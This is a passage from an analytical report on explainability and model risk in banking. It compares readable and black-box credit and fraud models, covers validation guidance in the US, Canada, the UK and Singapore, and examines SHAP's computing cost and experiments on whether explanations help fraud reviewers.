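Schwartz and colleagues trained three models on loans from LendingClub up to July 2015 and tested them on later loans. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.665, the gradient boosting program XGBoost 0.669, and an EBM 0.674. They did not tune the models extensively, so the EBM's small lead means little, but there is no sign that its readability reduced predictive performance. An EBM with 10 inputs did nearly as well as one with all 86. They chose the 10 from a SHAP ranking of the XGBoost model's inputs, so SHAP was used here to simplify a model rather than to justify decisions.

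Kanziga and colleagues found a much larger gap on a standard dataset of credit card customers in Taiwan, where XGBoost reached an AUC of 0.775 and logistic regression 0.719. Given 1,000 random pairs of one customer who defaulted and one who repaid, XGBoost would rate the defaulter as riskier in about 775 pairs and logistic regression in about 719. They also cite a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which models that combine many simpler ones, as XGBoost does, gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC.

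These gaps show what a bank may lose by using logistic regression, but it need not lose as much with an EBM. Weight of evidence fixes the shape of each input's effect before the regression starts, whereas an EBM learns all the shapes together and can add corrections for pairs of inputs. Studies outside banking support this. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an EBM and XGBoost both had an AUC of 0.843. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) reports that an additive model with interactions ranked in the top third of methods, though not first, on a large collection of tabular data sets.

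Small gains in accuracy can be worth a lot to a bank. Schwartz and colleagues cite estimates that machine learning could reduce the capital that banks must hold against losses by 12.4% to 17%. But an EBM is machine learning too, so these estimates are an argument against logistic regression, not against readable models in general. A bank that wants to replace its scorecard with a black box should first have to show that an EBM is not good enough.

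### When readable models are hard to read

A formula with 42 inputs can be read in full, but hardly anyone could use it to explain why a loan was refused. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) started with such a formula for loan default and simplified it in stages. They scored the models by PR-AUC, which is roughly the average share of flagged loans that really default, taken as the model flags more loans. Flagging loans at random would score 0.10.

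| Version of the loan model | PR-AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Formula with all 42 inputs | 0.886 |
| Formula with the six or seven strongest inputs | 0.885 |
| Same inputs, keeping only the direction of each effect | 0.642 |
| Scorecard that treats each input as high or low | 0.329 |

Dropping most of the inputs barely affected the model's value, but reducing the rest to "high" or "low" removed most of it. The last figure isn't a fair test of scorecards, because the researchers split every input at its median to isolate the effect of losing the exact values, whereas a bank would choose better cut-offs.

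A bank might decide with the full formula but show customers the simpler rule. The rule would then be a post-hoc explanation and, like any other, could misrepresent how the decision was made. The version that keeps only directions would rank roughly a fifth of all pairs of borrowers in the opposite order from the full formula.

The seven-input rule also shows how much a validator can learn by reading a model. It predicts default when, among other things, the borrower has paid back little and the last payment was small and long ago. A lender has this repayment information only after making the loan, so the model could not be used to assess applications, and its high accuracy does not show how well a readable model would assess them.

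The same rule counts high income as a sign of default, probably because income is correlated with the payment inputs. Correlation makes the parts of a readable model misleading, as it does with attributions. An EBM fits each input's curve in small steps, so it tends to split an effect between two correlated inputs. Each curve then understates how much the score would change if both inputs moved together.

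Corrections for pairs are harder still, because 86 inputs form 3,655 possible pairs, and research cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggests that people can follow only about seven rules. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pair corrections learned by EBMs are often too irregular to check against what experts know. Koike restricts each correction to a simple hump or dip and reports that, on six data sets, the resulting models are nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs.

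Even specialists may misread these corrections. Schwartz and colleagues found that the correction for loan size and income was higher for people with small loans and high incomes, and concluded that the model gave them a higher predicted risk of default than people with large loans and low incomes. That does not follow, because the model adds the correction to the separate curves for loan size and income, both of which were lower for the first group. If the curves lower that group's log-odds of default by 0.4 in total and the correction raises them by 0.1, the group's predicted risk is still below average. Adding nine pair corrections improved accuracy so little (by at most 0.4% on one measure) that the bank could leave them out.

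Readability also depends on the reader. In a survey by Lumadjeng and colleagues, people working in finance or risk mostly preferred a rule that gave only the direction of each effect, while AI researchers mostly preferred points. Only 14 respondents worked in finance or risk, and respondents were not told how accurate each version was.

A model is also no more readable than its inputs. One data set in the same study covered card fraud, and its inputs were anonymous mixtures of the original variables. A bank could not use even a two-line rule based on them to explain to a customer why it had blocked his payment.

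Finally, people can still dispute the reasons for a decision when the model is readable. The applicant refused with 560 points could have seen how the model added them up, but the bank would still have had to choose a comparison group before it could name the main reason for the refusal.

### Hybrid models

A bank that needs more accuracy than a readable model offers can add a correction to it. Kanziga and colleagues fit a scorecard, train XGBoost to predict the scorecard's errors, and add part of that prediction to the result. They then measure how much of the result comes from the scorecard:

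$$\rho = \frac{p_s}{p_s + |c|}$$

Here $p_s$ is the probability from the scorecard and *c* is the correction. In the Taiwanese data, this hybrid was as accurate as XGBoost alone. But the researchers call a result fully interpretable only if ρ is at least 0.9, and just 6.3% of customers had such a result.

They also looked at who received the least interpretable results (ρ below 0.7), using survey data from East Africa and a model that predicted whether people had a bank account, not whether they would default. Rural people received such results more often than urban people, by 18 percentage points, and people with at most primary education more often than the better educated, by 32 points.

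This suggests that disadvantaged applicants would more often get decisions that nobody can explain, but the formula probably exaggerates the problem. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours high probabilities. For example, a correction of 2 percentage points gives a ρ of 0.95 if the scorecard's probability is 40%, but 0.67 if it is 4%. Rural and less educated people are probably less likely to have bank accounts, so more of them would have a low ρ even if everyone's correction were the same size.

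Both a scorecard and this hybrid need a fixed list of inputs, so neither can use a letter, a payslip or an investigator's notes. A bank could have a language model extract facts from such documents and let a readable model make the decision. In the simplest version, the language model would fill in the five lines of the scorecard above from the applicant's documents, and the scorecard would add up the points. *CredWise* (2026) describes a related design, in which a credit-risk model is part of a larger workflow that also gathers supporting evidence.

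It would then be easy to explain how the scorecard uses the five facts, but not how the language model arrived at them. Suppose the applicant has never paid late, but the language model misreads a letter about a disputed bill and records a late payment. Her total rises from 8 to 17, and her estimated risk from 2.8% to 26.8%. A refusal letter that mentions the late payment would correctly report the scorecard's reason, but the late payment never happened. She would still be better off than if the language model had made the whole decision, because the letter names a fact that she can check and dispute.

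The bank can make errors easier to spot by requiring the language model to quote the passage behind each fact. The quotations do not show what the model overlooked, such as a second letter withdrawing the bill. To estimate how often that happens, employees would have to extract the same facts from a sample of files themselves. Keeping the list of facts short also makes an error in any one file less likely. Rudin points out that if a form has more than 130 entries and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, more than half of all forms will contain an error. With five entries, the figure is about 5%.

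This design suits a loan application better than a fraud investigation, which has no fixed list of inputs. An agent could fill in a checklist at the end of the investigation, and a scorecard could use it to determine whether to close the alert. The scorecard would explain that decision, but not why the agent looked where it did or why it stopped.

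## Model documentation and independent validation

A bank can document a model and have independent validators check it even if no one can interpret the model. This practice is older than SHAP. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks in the United States, issued guidance on examining credit scoring models in 1997, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

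### What the file contains and how a validator uses it

Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), gives a fairly full list of contents. Under OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, banks should document how to set up and run a model, its assumptions and method, the data behind it, the developers' tests, and any restrictions on its use. They should also record which experts contributed their judgement and how this affected the output. A separate inventory covers all models that carry more than negligible risk, with the version, owner, reviewer, approved uses and next review date of each. For the model that refused the loan in the first example, the main entries might be:

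| Entry | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Estimate the chance that an applicant for an unsecured loan of up to £25,000 will miss three payments within a year |
| Inputs | 34 fields from the form and the credit bureau, each with its source, permitted range and treatment when missing |
| Method | Gradient boosting, with the settings the developers chose and why |
| Expert judgement | Credit officers removed two inputs that they expected to become unreliable |
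| Tests | AUC of 0.76 on loans made after the training data ended |
| Limits | Not for self-employed applicants, who were under 1% of the training data |
| Version | 4.2, in use since 3 March |

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and FDIC, divides validation into three parts. To assess conceptual soundness, the validator examines the model's design, for example by asking why the developers chose a one-year window or by building a simpler model for comparison. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. If a model gives each of 2,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default, about 100 should default, and if defaults are independent, the number will usually fall between 80 and 120. A total of 160 would then mean that either the model is wrong about these borrowers or conditions have changed. The third part,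 monitoring, repeats such comparisons while the model is in use.

Outcomes analysis works just as well on a model nobody can interpret, but it needs a validator whom the developers can't ignore. The guidance calls this kind of review "effective challenge", and the people who provide it need expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed.

### What the file takes for granted

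Documentation and independent validation suit the loan model because it has a stated purpose, known inputs, a fixed version and an output that the bank can compare with outcomes. The bank cannot be sure of any of these with an agent that uses a supplier's language model to investigate fraud alerts.

Developers build a credit model for one purpose, but suppliers train language models for many, so the bank sets the purpose in a prompt, the written instructions that accompany each task. The bank can easily document that purpose, for example as summarising the payments behind an alert. But the supplier's own tests will mostly concern other tasks, and the purpose can change without any change to the software. An investigator who asks the same tool whether to close the alert is using it for advice instead of a summary. Under the US guidance, a bank that extends a model beyond its original use should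 consider further analysis, but it can do this only if someone notices the extension. A bank can keep the purpose fairly stable by allowing only prompts that it has approved.

Restoring known inputs is harder with a language model, because it accepts any text. The loan model accepts only 34 fields, and the validator can check the range of each. Banks often connect a language model to a search tool that finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, in their review for supervisors, list this among the ways to make outputs more reliable, because it confines the model to a specific body of information. But the input then also depends on what the search returns. A search that picks five passages out of 1,000 can produce more than eight trillion different sets for the same question. Most of those sets will never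 occur, but the validator can't tell in advance which ones will. Some of the documents may come from outside the bank, such as a letter from the customer under investigation.

Validation requires a fixed version because the results apply only to the system tested. The loan model stays at version 4.2 until the bank replaces it. The agent consists of the supplier's model, the bank's prompt, the document collection and the tools it can call, and a change to any of them can change what it does. If the supplier updates the model each quarter, the bank edits the prompt each month and employees add documents every day, the system will have changed before a six-week validation ends. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that the rules often require a process for model changes without making clear what counts as a change to an AI model.

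During OSFI's consultation, Canadian firms asked how they could approve modifications to a model that keeps learning. OSFI replied that each institution should set its own criteria for when such a model has materially changed. The firms also asked for a grace period to validate suppliers' updates after deployment. OSFI refused, though a bank may adopt an exceptions policy that lets it use a model for limited, specific purposes before validation is complete. A contract that let the bank keep using a fixed version until it had tested the next one would solve the problem of suppliers' updates. The bank would still need to control its own prompts and documents as strictly as it controls a credit model's code.

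An unchanged system can give different answers to the same question because a language model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely options. If the agent recommends closing an alert on one run, it may therefore recommend something else on the next.

Finally, the validator needs something to compare the output with. A credit model's predictions can be checked against whether borrowers repay, but there is no single correct note on a fraud alert. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial supervisor, on the difficulty of finding ready-made correct answers for testing some newer uses of generative AI. The recommendation to close or escalate an alert is easier to check than the note, but normally nobody reviews closed alerts. A validator can have people reinvestigate a sample, but a small sample gives only weak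 evidence. If 100 closed alerts turn out to contain no missed fraud, the true rate of missed fraud could still be as high as about 3%.

Credit models never fully met this assumption either, since a bank does not find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. But it does observe whether thousands of accepted borrowers repay, and it can define default in advance.

### Incomplete files and unhelpful ones

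When a validator can't tell from a system's documentation how the system will behave, more disclosure helps only if the documentation is missing information. The validator may already have all the information and still be unable to use it.

Documentation is often incomplete for systems that banks buy from suppliers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that half the respondents to the 2024 UK survey only partly understood the AI they used, because of third-party models. Suppliers may refuse to explain how a model works or what data they trained it on, to protect trade secrets. A bank can negotiate for more information, and in the EU, a code of practice for model providers includes a form that sets out what they need to share. Information may also be missing about another company's language model on which the supplier has built its product. Asked about this, OSFI said that a review should cover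 the models that feed into the supplier's.

Supervisors disagree about what a bank may do when a model's documentation is incomplete. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, US supervisors accepted in their 2011 guidance that banks might have to rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs to see how the output changes). Japan's supervisor concedes that validation may have to use the best available information. OSFI makes each bank responsible for obtaining adequate documents, with no exception for unwilling suppliers. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates is the strictest and says a bank must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it.

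Read literally, the Emirati rule would exclude language models even if their suppliers disclosed everything. Some companies publish all the parameters of their models, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that it remains difficult to assess how such models will behave. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and reading them would not help anyone predict what the model would write about a fraud alert. By contrast, anyone with complete documentation of the five-line scorecard in the previous section could work out any applicant's result by hand.

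To distinguish an incomplete file from a system whose behavior can't be predicted from documentation, a validator can give someone the file and some new cases and ask them to predict what the system will do with each. If the predictions improve when the supplier discloses more, the file was incomplete. If they don't, the bank has to run the system to find out how it behaves, and a longer file won't help the supervisor. A credit model made of thousands of decision trees falls in between. Nobody can predict its scores by reading the trees, but the validator can run them on any application and get the same score each time.

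Complete files are useful even when they don't help with prediction. The Federal Reserve cites continuity of operations and the tracking of recommendations, responses and exceptions as benefits. After an incident, a bank could also use a record of the version, prompt and documents in use that day to identify which system to investigate.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

SR 11-7 was the main US guidance on model risk for 15 years. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued it in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. It did not treat explainability as a separate subject, but it called for business units to be able to question a model's assumptions when its outputs didn't make sense, which is hard when nobody understands how the model works. A 2021 OCC handbook for examiners was more explicit. If a model's conceptual soundness was difficult to evaluate, someone had to determine whether the model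 was explainable enough for its particular use. Examiners were also to assess whether a bank's risk ratings took explainability into account.

SR 26-2, the joint guidance of 17 April 2026, replaced SR 11-7. On the same day, the OCC rescinded the handbook booklet and the 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The new guidance does not use the word "explainability". It says that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others.

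This is a sensible concession, because gradient boosting gives a validator no economic theory to assess. But the substitutes are weaker than they sound. The guidance does not define interpretability measures, and if a bank takes them to mean SHAP, the validator faces all of SHAP's difficulties with correlated inputs. Benchmarking can show that two models agree, as the loan-size and repayment models did, but not that either has learned something sensible.

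The guidance is voluntary. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors may still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from managing model risk badly. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Footnote 3 of the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management should guide its controls on tools the guidance does not cover. Many agents might have been out of scope anyway, because the guidance defines a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, and an agent that writes a note on a fraud alert does not produce a quantitative estimate. Credit scoring models and most card fraud models remain in scope.

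The guidance can cover one part of a decision and not another. When a language model misreads a letter and passes a false fact to a scorecard, as in the previous section, the guidance applies to the scorecard, which worked correctly, but not to the language model that made the mistake. A careful validator could still find the error, because the guidance treats the quality of a model's inputs as part of that model's risk.

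American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, argues that the agencies were right to remove a framework that did not fit language models but wrong to put nothing in its place. It predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they test and challenge their agents. It also notes that SR 11-7 governed individual models with named owners and validators, whereas one agent's output may be another's input, so a flawed decision can spread. The piece calls the agencies silent on what replaces the old expectations, overlooking the second half of footnote 3, which tells banks to use their own judgement. But that instruction gives a validator no method, and a bank could face criticism for governing an agent badly without having been told what good governance involves.

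The American Bankers Association, by contrast, welcomed the change, saying it made room for responsible innovation. Applying the old rules rigidly to language models would have produced a lot of unhelpful documentation. The agencies said in April that they planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents. The OCC published a framework in November 2026, which is discussed later with the limits on agents.

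### Canada, the United Kingdom and Singapore

Other supervisors have kept explainability in their rules, with different ideas of what it is for.

| | In effect | Firms covered | Role of explainability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, SR 26-2 | April 2026 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Interpretability measures are one option for assessing a model's design |
| Canada, E-23 | May 2027 | All federally regulated financial institutions | Banks set a required level for each model and check it at review and deployment |
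| UK, SS1/23 | May 2024 | Firms with permission to calculate capital using their own models | Lack of it makes a model count as more complex |
| Singapore, AI guidelines | October 2027, with explainability by October 2028 | All financial institutions | One of the controls over an AI system's life, and a factor in choosing suppliers |

OSFI published the final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, according to Blakes' *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management and AI Use*. On scope, OSFI took the opposite course from the US agencies. When firms asked how its expectations for generative AI compared with those for traditional models, it replied that its principles do not vary with the type of algorithm. Before building a model, Canadian banks should decide how much explainability it needs, taking into account its purpose, its autonomy, the law and its effect on customers. Reviewers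 then confirm that the outputs are "appropriately explainable", and at deployment the bank makes sure the explanations reach the people who need them.

Setting the explainability requirement before building a model is good practice, because developers who have already finished a black box will be tempted to conclude that it needs little explaining. But OSFI sets no minimum level of explainability. A bank may also approve a model with known weaknesses if it has compensating controls, or if the people responsible for the model justify its use. Two banks could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same language model and both comply.

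The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) sets out five principles and asks banks to treat model risk as a discipline in its own right. According to the regulator's *PS6/23* (2023), the final policy applies only to firms with approval to use internal models to calculate capital requirements. A smaller UK lender without that approval could therefore refuse loans using a black-box model and not be covered. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that banks covered by the policy should understand a model's merits and limitations and communicate them to its users.

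The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its final guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. They cover all forms of AI, and MAS intends to consult in 2027 on what further guidance AI agents need, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* in The Business Times. In its earlier proposal, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025) said that firms should assess an AI system's risk by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. The final version places particular emphasis on AI from suppliers. Before adopting it, a bank should assess its transparency and explainability and plan for unexpected behaviour, according to *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* in The Straits Times. Uses with a high impact on customers, such as credit decisions, need stricter scrutiny.

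A bank should add its own controls if a supplier's assurances fall short, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责*. If the risk still exceeds its limits, the bank should consider restricting, suspending or replacing the service. This guidance is more useful than the Emirati rule because it sets out what to do when a bank doesn't fully understand a system.

### The Financial Stability Institute's proposals

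Most of these regimes are risk-based, so the riskier a model, the more often and the more thoroughly a bank must review it. Complexity and uncertainty both raise a model's risk rating. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Financial Stability Institute, find it somewhat ironic that an unexplainable model in an important use will therefore get a high rating, which brings stricter requirements, many of them requirements to explain the model.

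It is reasonable to examine a model more closely when it is less well understood. A bank can comply if this means more testing; difficulty arises only if it means asking for more explanation.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose tightening the rules first. For decisions in critical activities, banks could have to use interpretable models, or at least explain black-box models with several methods suited to different audiences. Banks would also set an explainability standard for each kind of use and document how each high-impact model meets it. Developers who chose a complex model would have to justify the choice by showing how much it outperformed simpler ones across a variety of scenarios.

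The more consequential proposal is a waiver. Supervisors could allow a complex model that falls short of the standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. The shortfall would have to be limited, and supervisors would consider how risky the use was. The bank would also need safeguards:

- frequent tests, some of them by outsiders, of whether outputs stay consistent under varying conditions
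- continuous monitoring of outputs
- stronger data governance and human oversight
- automatic circuit breakers that halt the model in extreme or unexpected situations
- for uses that could seriously harm the bank or its customers, readiness to stop using the model as soon as a flaw appears

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that a ban would keep banks from managing risk and serving customers better. They treat capital requirements separately, because there a model's errors can leave the bank without enough capital to absorb losses. The Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards, warned in 2001 that a black box which staff did not understand well gave no confidence in a bank's ratings. Some banks, including Intesa Sanpaolo, have nonetheless used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk. Such models can fail existing rules because the rules require estimates to be "plausible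 and intuitive". According to Dutch supervisors, an unintuitive estimate is sometimes better.

As a compromise, supervisors could allow complex models only for certain types of risk and exposure, or apply a higher output floor. An output floor limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total from which supervisors calculate minimum capital. If a bank's risk-weighted assets are £10 billion under the standard method and £6 billion under its own model, Basel III's floor of 72.5% of the standard figure means the bank must use £7.25 billion. A floor of 85% would raise that to £8.5 billion and, at a minimum capital ratio of 8%, increase the capital requirement from £580 million to £680 million.

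The floor works without any explanation, but it protects only the total. A model that rates risky borrowers as safe will still steer the bank towards lending to them. The floor also weakens the incentive the proposal is meant to preserve, since a bank whose model really is better gains nothing from any improvement below the floor.

The waiver is open to several objections, one of which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention themselves. OSFI and the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, have argued that complex models do not always predict better than readable ones. The explainable boosting machine that matched XGBoost on LendingClub loans is one example. If this holds generally, few credit models will qualify for the waiver. Language models raise the opposite problem. No readable model can draft a fraud investigation, so there may be nothing simpler to compare them with. The fairest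 comparison would be with the bank's own investigators on the same alerts.

Because faithfulness is hard to measure, it is also unclear how a supervisor would decide whether a model's shortfall in explainability is limited. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect that poor explainability may confine language models to low-risk work, so they probably do not intend the waiver to cover an agent that closes fraud alerts on its own.

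A more serious objection is that very good performance can be a sign of error. Anyone who read the seven-input loan rule in the previous section could see that its accuracy came from information from after the loan. A black box with the same flaw would have qualified for the waiver because of its results, and the bank would have found the flaw only by checking when each input became available. A supervisor could reduce this risk by granting the waiver only after the bank has shown the better performance on live decisions.

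The waiver would also leave the lender's duties to refused applicants unchanged, because a supervisor can relax only its own rules on model risk. The lender would still have to give specific reasons under US law or an account of the logic under the GDPR. Insurance supervisors are more cautious than Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. In guidance that the paper summarises, they suggest that firms could use complex AI only to challenge traditional models, or consider simpler models where the risks are high or the explanation tools are limited.

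How well the safeguards work depends on how quickly errors are discovered. A circuit breaker suits card payments because customers complain within minutes when a bank wrongly blocks a payment, and the bank can see a sudden rise in blocked payments the same day. A flaw in a lending model may become apparent only after a year of missed payments, and by then the bank will have made thousands more loans. Human oversight has a different weakness. An employee who does not know why the model made a recommendation has little basis for overruling it unless she investigates the case herself.

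## Explaining single cases and testing whole systems at high volume

Investigating a case before overruling a model takes an employee several minutes. A bank may have enough staff to do this for loan applications, but a large bank's fraud model scores so many payments that employees can look at only a tiny share of them. Even good explanations of single payments therefore help employees check very few of the model's decisions.

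### Fifty million payments a day

Suppose a bank's fraud model scores 50 million payments a day and holds 0.1% of them, or 50,000, for an employee to review. At five minutes each, the reviews take 250,000 minutes a day, or about 520 eight-hour shifts. The same calculation applies to a bank that wants employees to approve every action its agents take.

The five minutes is an assumption. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, assumes a median of six minutes and notes that there is no public source for the figure. Some of its simulated reviews take much longer, so the average is about 7.2 minutes. At that average, reviewing one payment in a thousand would require almost 750 shifts. Professional analysts in an experiment described below took about a minute per order, and at that pace the same number of reviews would require about 100 shifts.

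Now suppose a software update introduces a fault. When a customer replaces a lost card, the system no longer connects the new card with her earlier payments, so the model scores her as if she had no history. Payments on recently replaced cards make up 0.5% of the total, or 250,000 a day, and the model wrongly holds 2% of them. The fault affects only one decision in 10,000, but that is 5,000 customers a day.

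A validator who reads explanations of 300 payments chosen at random will probably see none of these cases. The chance that her sample includes at least one is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{300} \approx 3\%$$

For a 95% chance she would need about 30,000 explanations, and reading them at five minutes each would take more than 300 shifts.

She would do better to sample only from the held payments. One in ten of those is held because of the fault, so 300 explanations would include about 30 such cases. This works only because the fault makes the model hold payments. If the fault made the model let fraud through instead, none of the affected payments would be among those held.

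She would also have to recognise the cases. SHAP would accurately show that most of the model's high score comes from the missing payment history, which sounds like a sensible reason for suspicion. The employees who review held payments already see all 5,000 cases, about ten per shift, and each looks like an ordinary false alarm. They release the payment and have no reason to think the cases share a cause.

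Explanations are more useful when the bank counts how often each reason appears. If a missing history was the top reason for 4% of held payments before the update, it would be the top reason for about 14% afterwards, a jump that would be hard to overlook. To do this, the bank has to compute an explanation for every held payment.

### What SHAP costs to compute

SHAP averages an input's contribution over all combinations of the other inputs, and each additional input doubles the number of combinations. Fifty inputs have 2⁵⁰ (about 1.1 quadrillion) combinations. If the model takes a millionth of a second per run, running it once for each combination would take nearly 36 years for a single payment. SHAP also needs several runs per combination to average over different values for the inputs left out of the combination.

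General-purpose SHAP software therefore samples random orders of the inputs. For each order, it reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much the score changes at each step. With 50 inputs, ten orders and 100 comparison cases to fill in the values not yet revealed, this takes about 50,000 model runs, or a twentieth of a second at the same speed. The attributions contain random error, and halving that error takes four times as many orders.

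Exact calculation is much faster for models made of decision trees. Whether a payment reaches a particular endpoint of a tree depends only on the inputs tested on the path to it. If each path has at most six tests, it involves at most six inputs, which have at most 64 combinations, and the tree has at most 64 endpoints. An input's share for a sum of models is the sum of its shares for each model, so the software can handle each endpoint separately and add up the results. For 500 trees, this takes about two million simple steps instead of a quadrillion runs. TreeSHAP, the best-known algorithm of this kind, is more efficient still because it does not list the 64 combinations.

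TreeSHAP is "exact" only in the sense that it has no sampling error. One version fills in absent values from comparison cases, while another uses the number of training cases that followed each branch. The two versions can give different attributions when inputs are correlated.

Many fraud models are built from decision trees, and *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) notes that such models are common in payments because they process large volumes quickly. *ChequeMark* (2026), a system for detecting fraudulent business deposits, computes exact SHAP values fast enough to explain deposits as it scores them. A bank can also reduce the work by explaining only suspicious payments, as the design in *A Dual-Path Generative Framework for Zero-Day Fraud Detection in Banking Systems* (2026) does to keep delays below 50 milliseconds. If each explanation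 took 50 milliseconds, one processor would need about 42 minutes to explain all 50,000 held payments.

Computing time is a serious obstacle when each run of the model is slow. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) applied SHAP to language models that classify financial records, and used only four random orders and five comparison cases to limit model calls. With the 20 inputs in its bankruptcy data, each explanation still takes at least 400 calls. At half a second per call, one machine would need almost four months to explain a single day's held payments. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) explained only 250 cases from each data set for the same reason. But a bank that uses a tree-based model and ordinary SHAP can't plausibly blame computing time for leaving payments unexplained.

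### Do explanations help reviewers?

Explanations that make reviewers faster or more accurate could be worth providing even if they never expose a fault. Two experiments tested for these benefits with the same three professional fraud analysts, using real orders from an online retailer. The retailer's model automatically approved low-risk orders and rejected high-risk ones, so the analysts saw mainly the uncertain cases.

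Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, first showed the analysts only the details of each order, then added the model's score, and finally added an explanation. Each explanation listed the six inputs with the largest attributions, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for tree-based models. The analysts reviewed 200 orders in each of the first two conditions and 300 with explanations from each method.

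Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment in a more realistic setting. They used 500 orders per condition and let the analysts pass doubtful orders to a senior colleague. They also added two sham explanations. One listed randomly chosen inputs, and the other listed obviously irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

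| What the analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds per order | 2022: accuracy | 2022: seconds per order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 |
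| Details, score and random inputs | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 56.3 |
| Details, score and irrelevant inputs | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 62.2 |

In 2021, half the orders were fraudulent, so guessing would have been 50% accurate. Seeing the score made the analysts faster but no more accurate than guessing. Accuracy recovered somewhat when they also saw explanations, but the difference from the score alone was not statistically significant. LIME's explanations varied little from order to order. They used only 34 of the 111 available inputs, and one input appeared in about 90% of them.

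In 2022, the score made the analysts faster and more accurate, but adding explanations did not measurably improve their accuracy. Real explanations did no better than random ones. The real explanations also slowed the analysts down, by 16 seconds per order with SHAP. About 6 of those seconds came from analysts passing slightly more orders to a senior colleague, since each order passed on added a ten-minute penalty to the recorded time. If the whole slowdown also occurred at the bank with 50,000 held payments, it would add about 28 shifts a day.

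Accuracy is a poor measure here because only 15% of the orders in the second experiment were fraudulent, so approving every order would have been 85% accurate. Amarasinghe and colleagues also estimated how much revenue the analysts' mistakes cost the retailer. They counted a missed fraud at three times the order's value and a wrongly rejected order at 0.8 times. By this measure, the analysts lost 8.9% of possible revenue with the score alone, 9.7% with SHAP and 11.6% with LIME. Analysts who saw LIME were the most accurate but lost the most revenue, because they approved more orders and caught 39% of the frauds instead of 49%. None of these differences in revenue or detection was statistically significant.

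With only three analysts, neither experiment can rule out a modest benefit. The order of the conditions may also have affected the results, since SHAP came first among the explanations and the sham ones came last. By then the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations. The clearest effect of the explanations was on the analysts' confidence. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and of 27% to 36% with real explanations.

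Later experiments with other people and tasks mostly produced similar results. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between types of AI assistance when inexperienced participants judged loan applications. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 members of the public to make 20 predictions each about people's incomes or students' results. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and most also saw its written explanation. The explanations did not change accuracy, but they made people follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong. On average across the research, explanations add little to AI advice alone, and studies with a higher risk of bias tend to report larger gains.

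In *Credit where credit is due*, an FCA research note, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) investigated whether explanations help people notice faults. They showed 8,860 UK adults five credit decisions, three of them wrong. One group saw all the data available to the algorithm. Others saw which inputs mattered, and some of those also saw the exact rule. In one case, the algorithm refused an applicant because it had ignored her income of £280,000. Of those who saw only the data, 51% challenged the refusal, compared with 31% of those who saw the rule. Yet the group that saw the rule was slightly more confident in challenging wrong decisions, at about 76% against 72%.

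Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule may check whether the algorithm followed it, not whether the rule makes sense. Fraud reviewers could easily make the same mistake with replaced cards. They might correctly see that the model reacted to a missing payment history but not ask why the history is missing.

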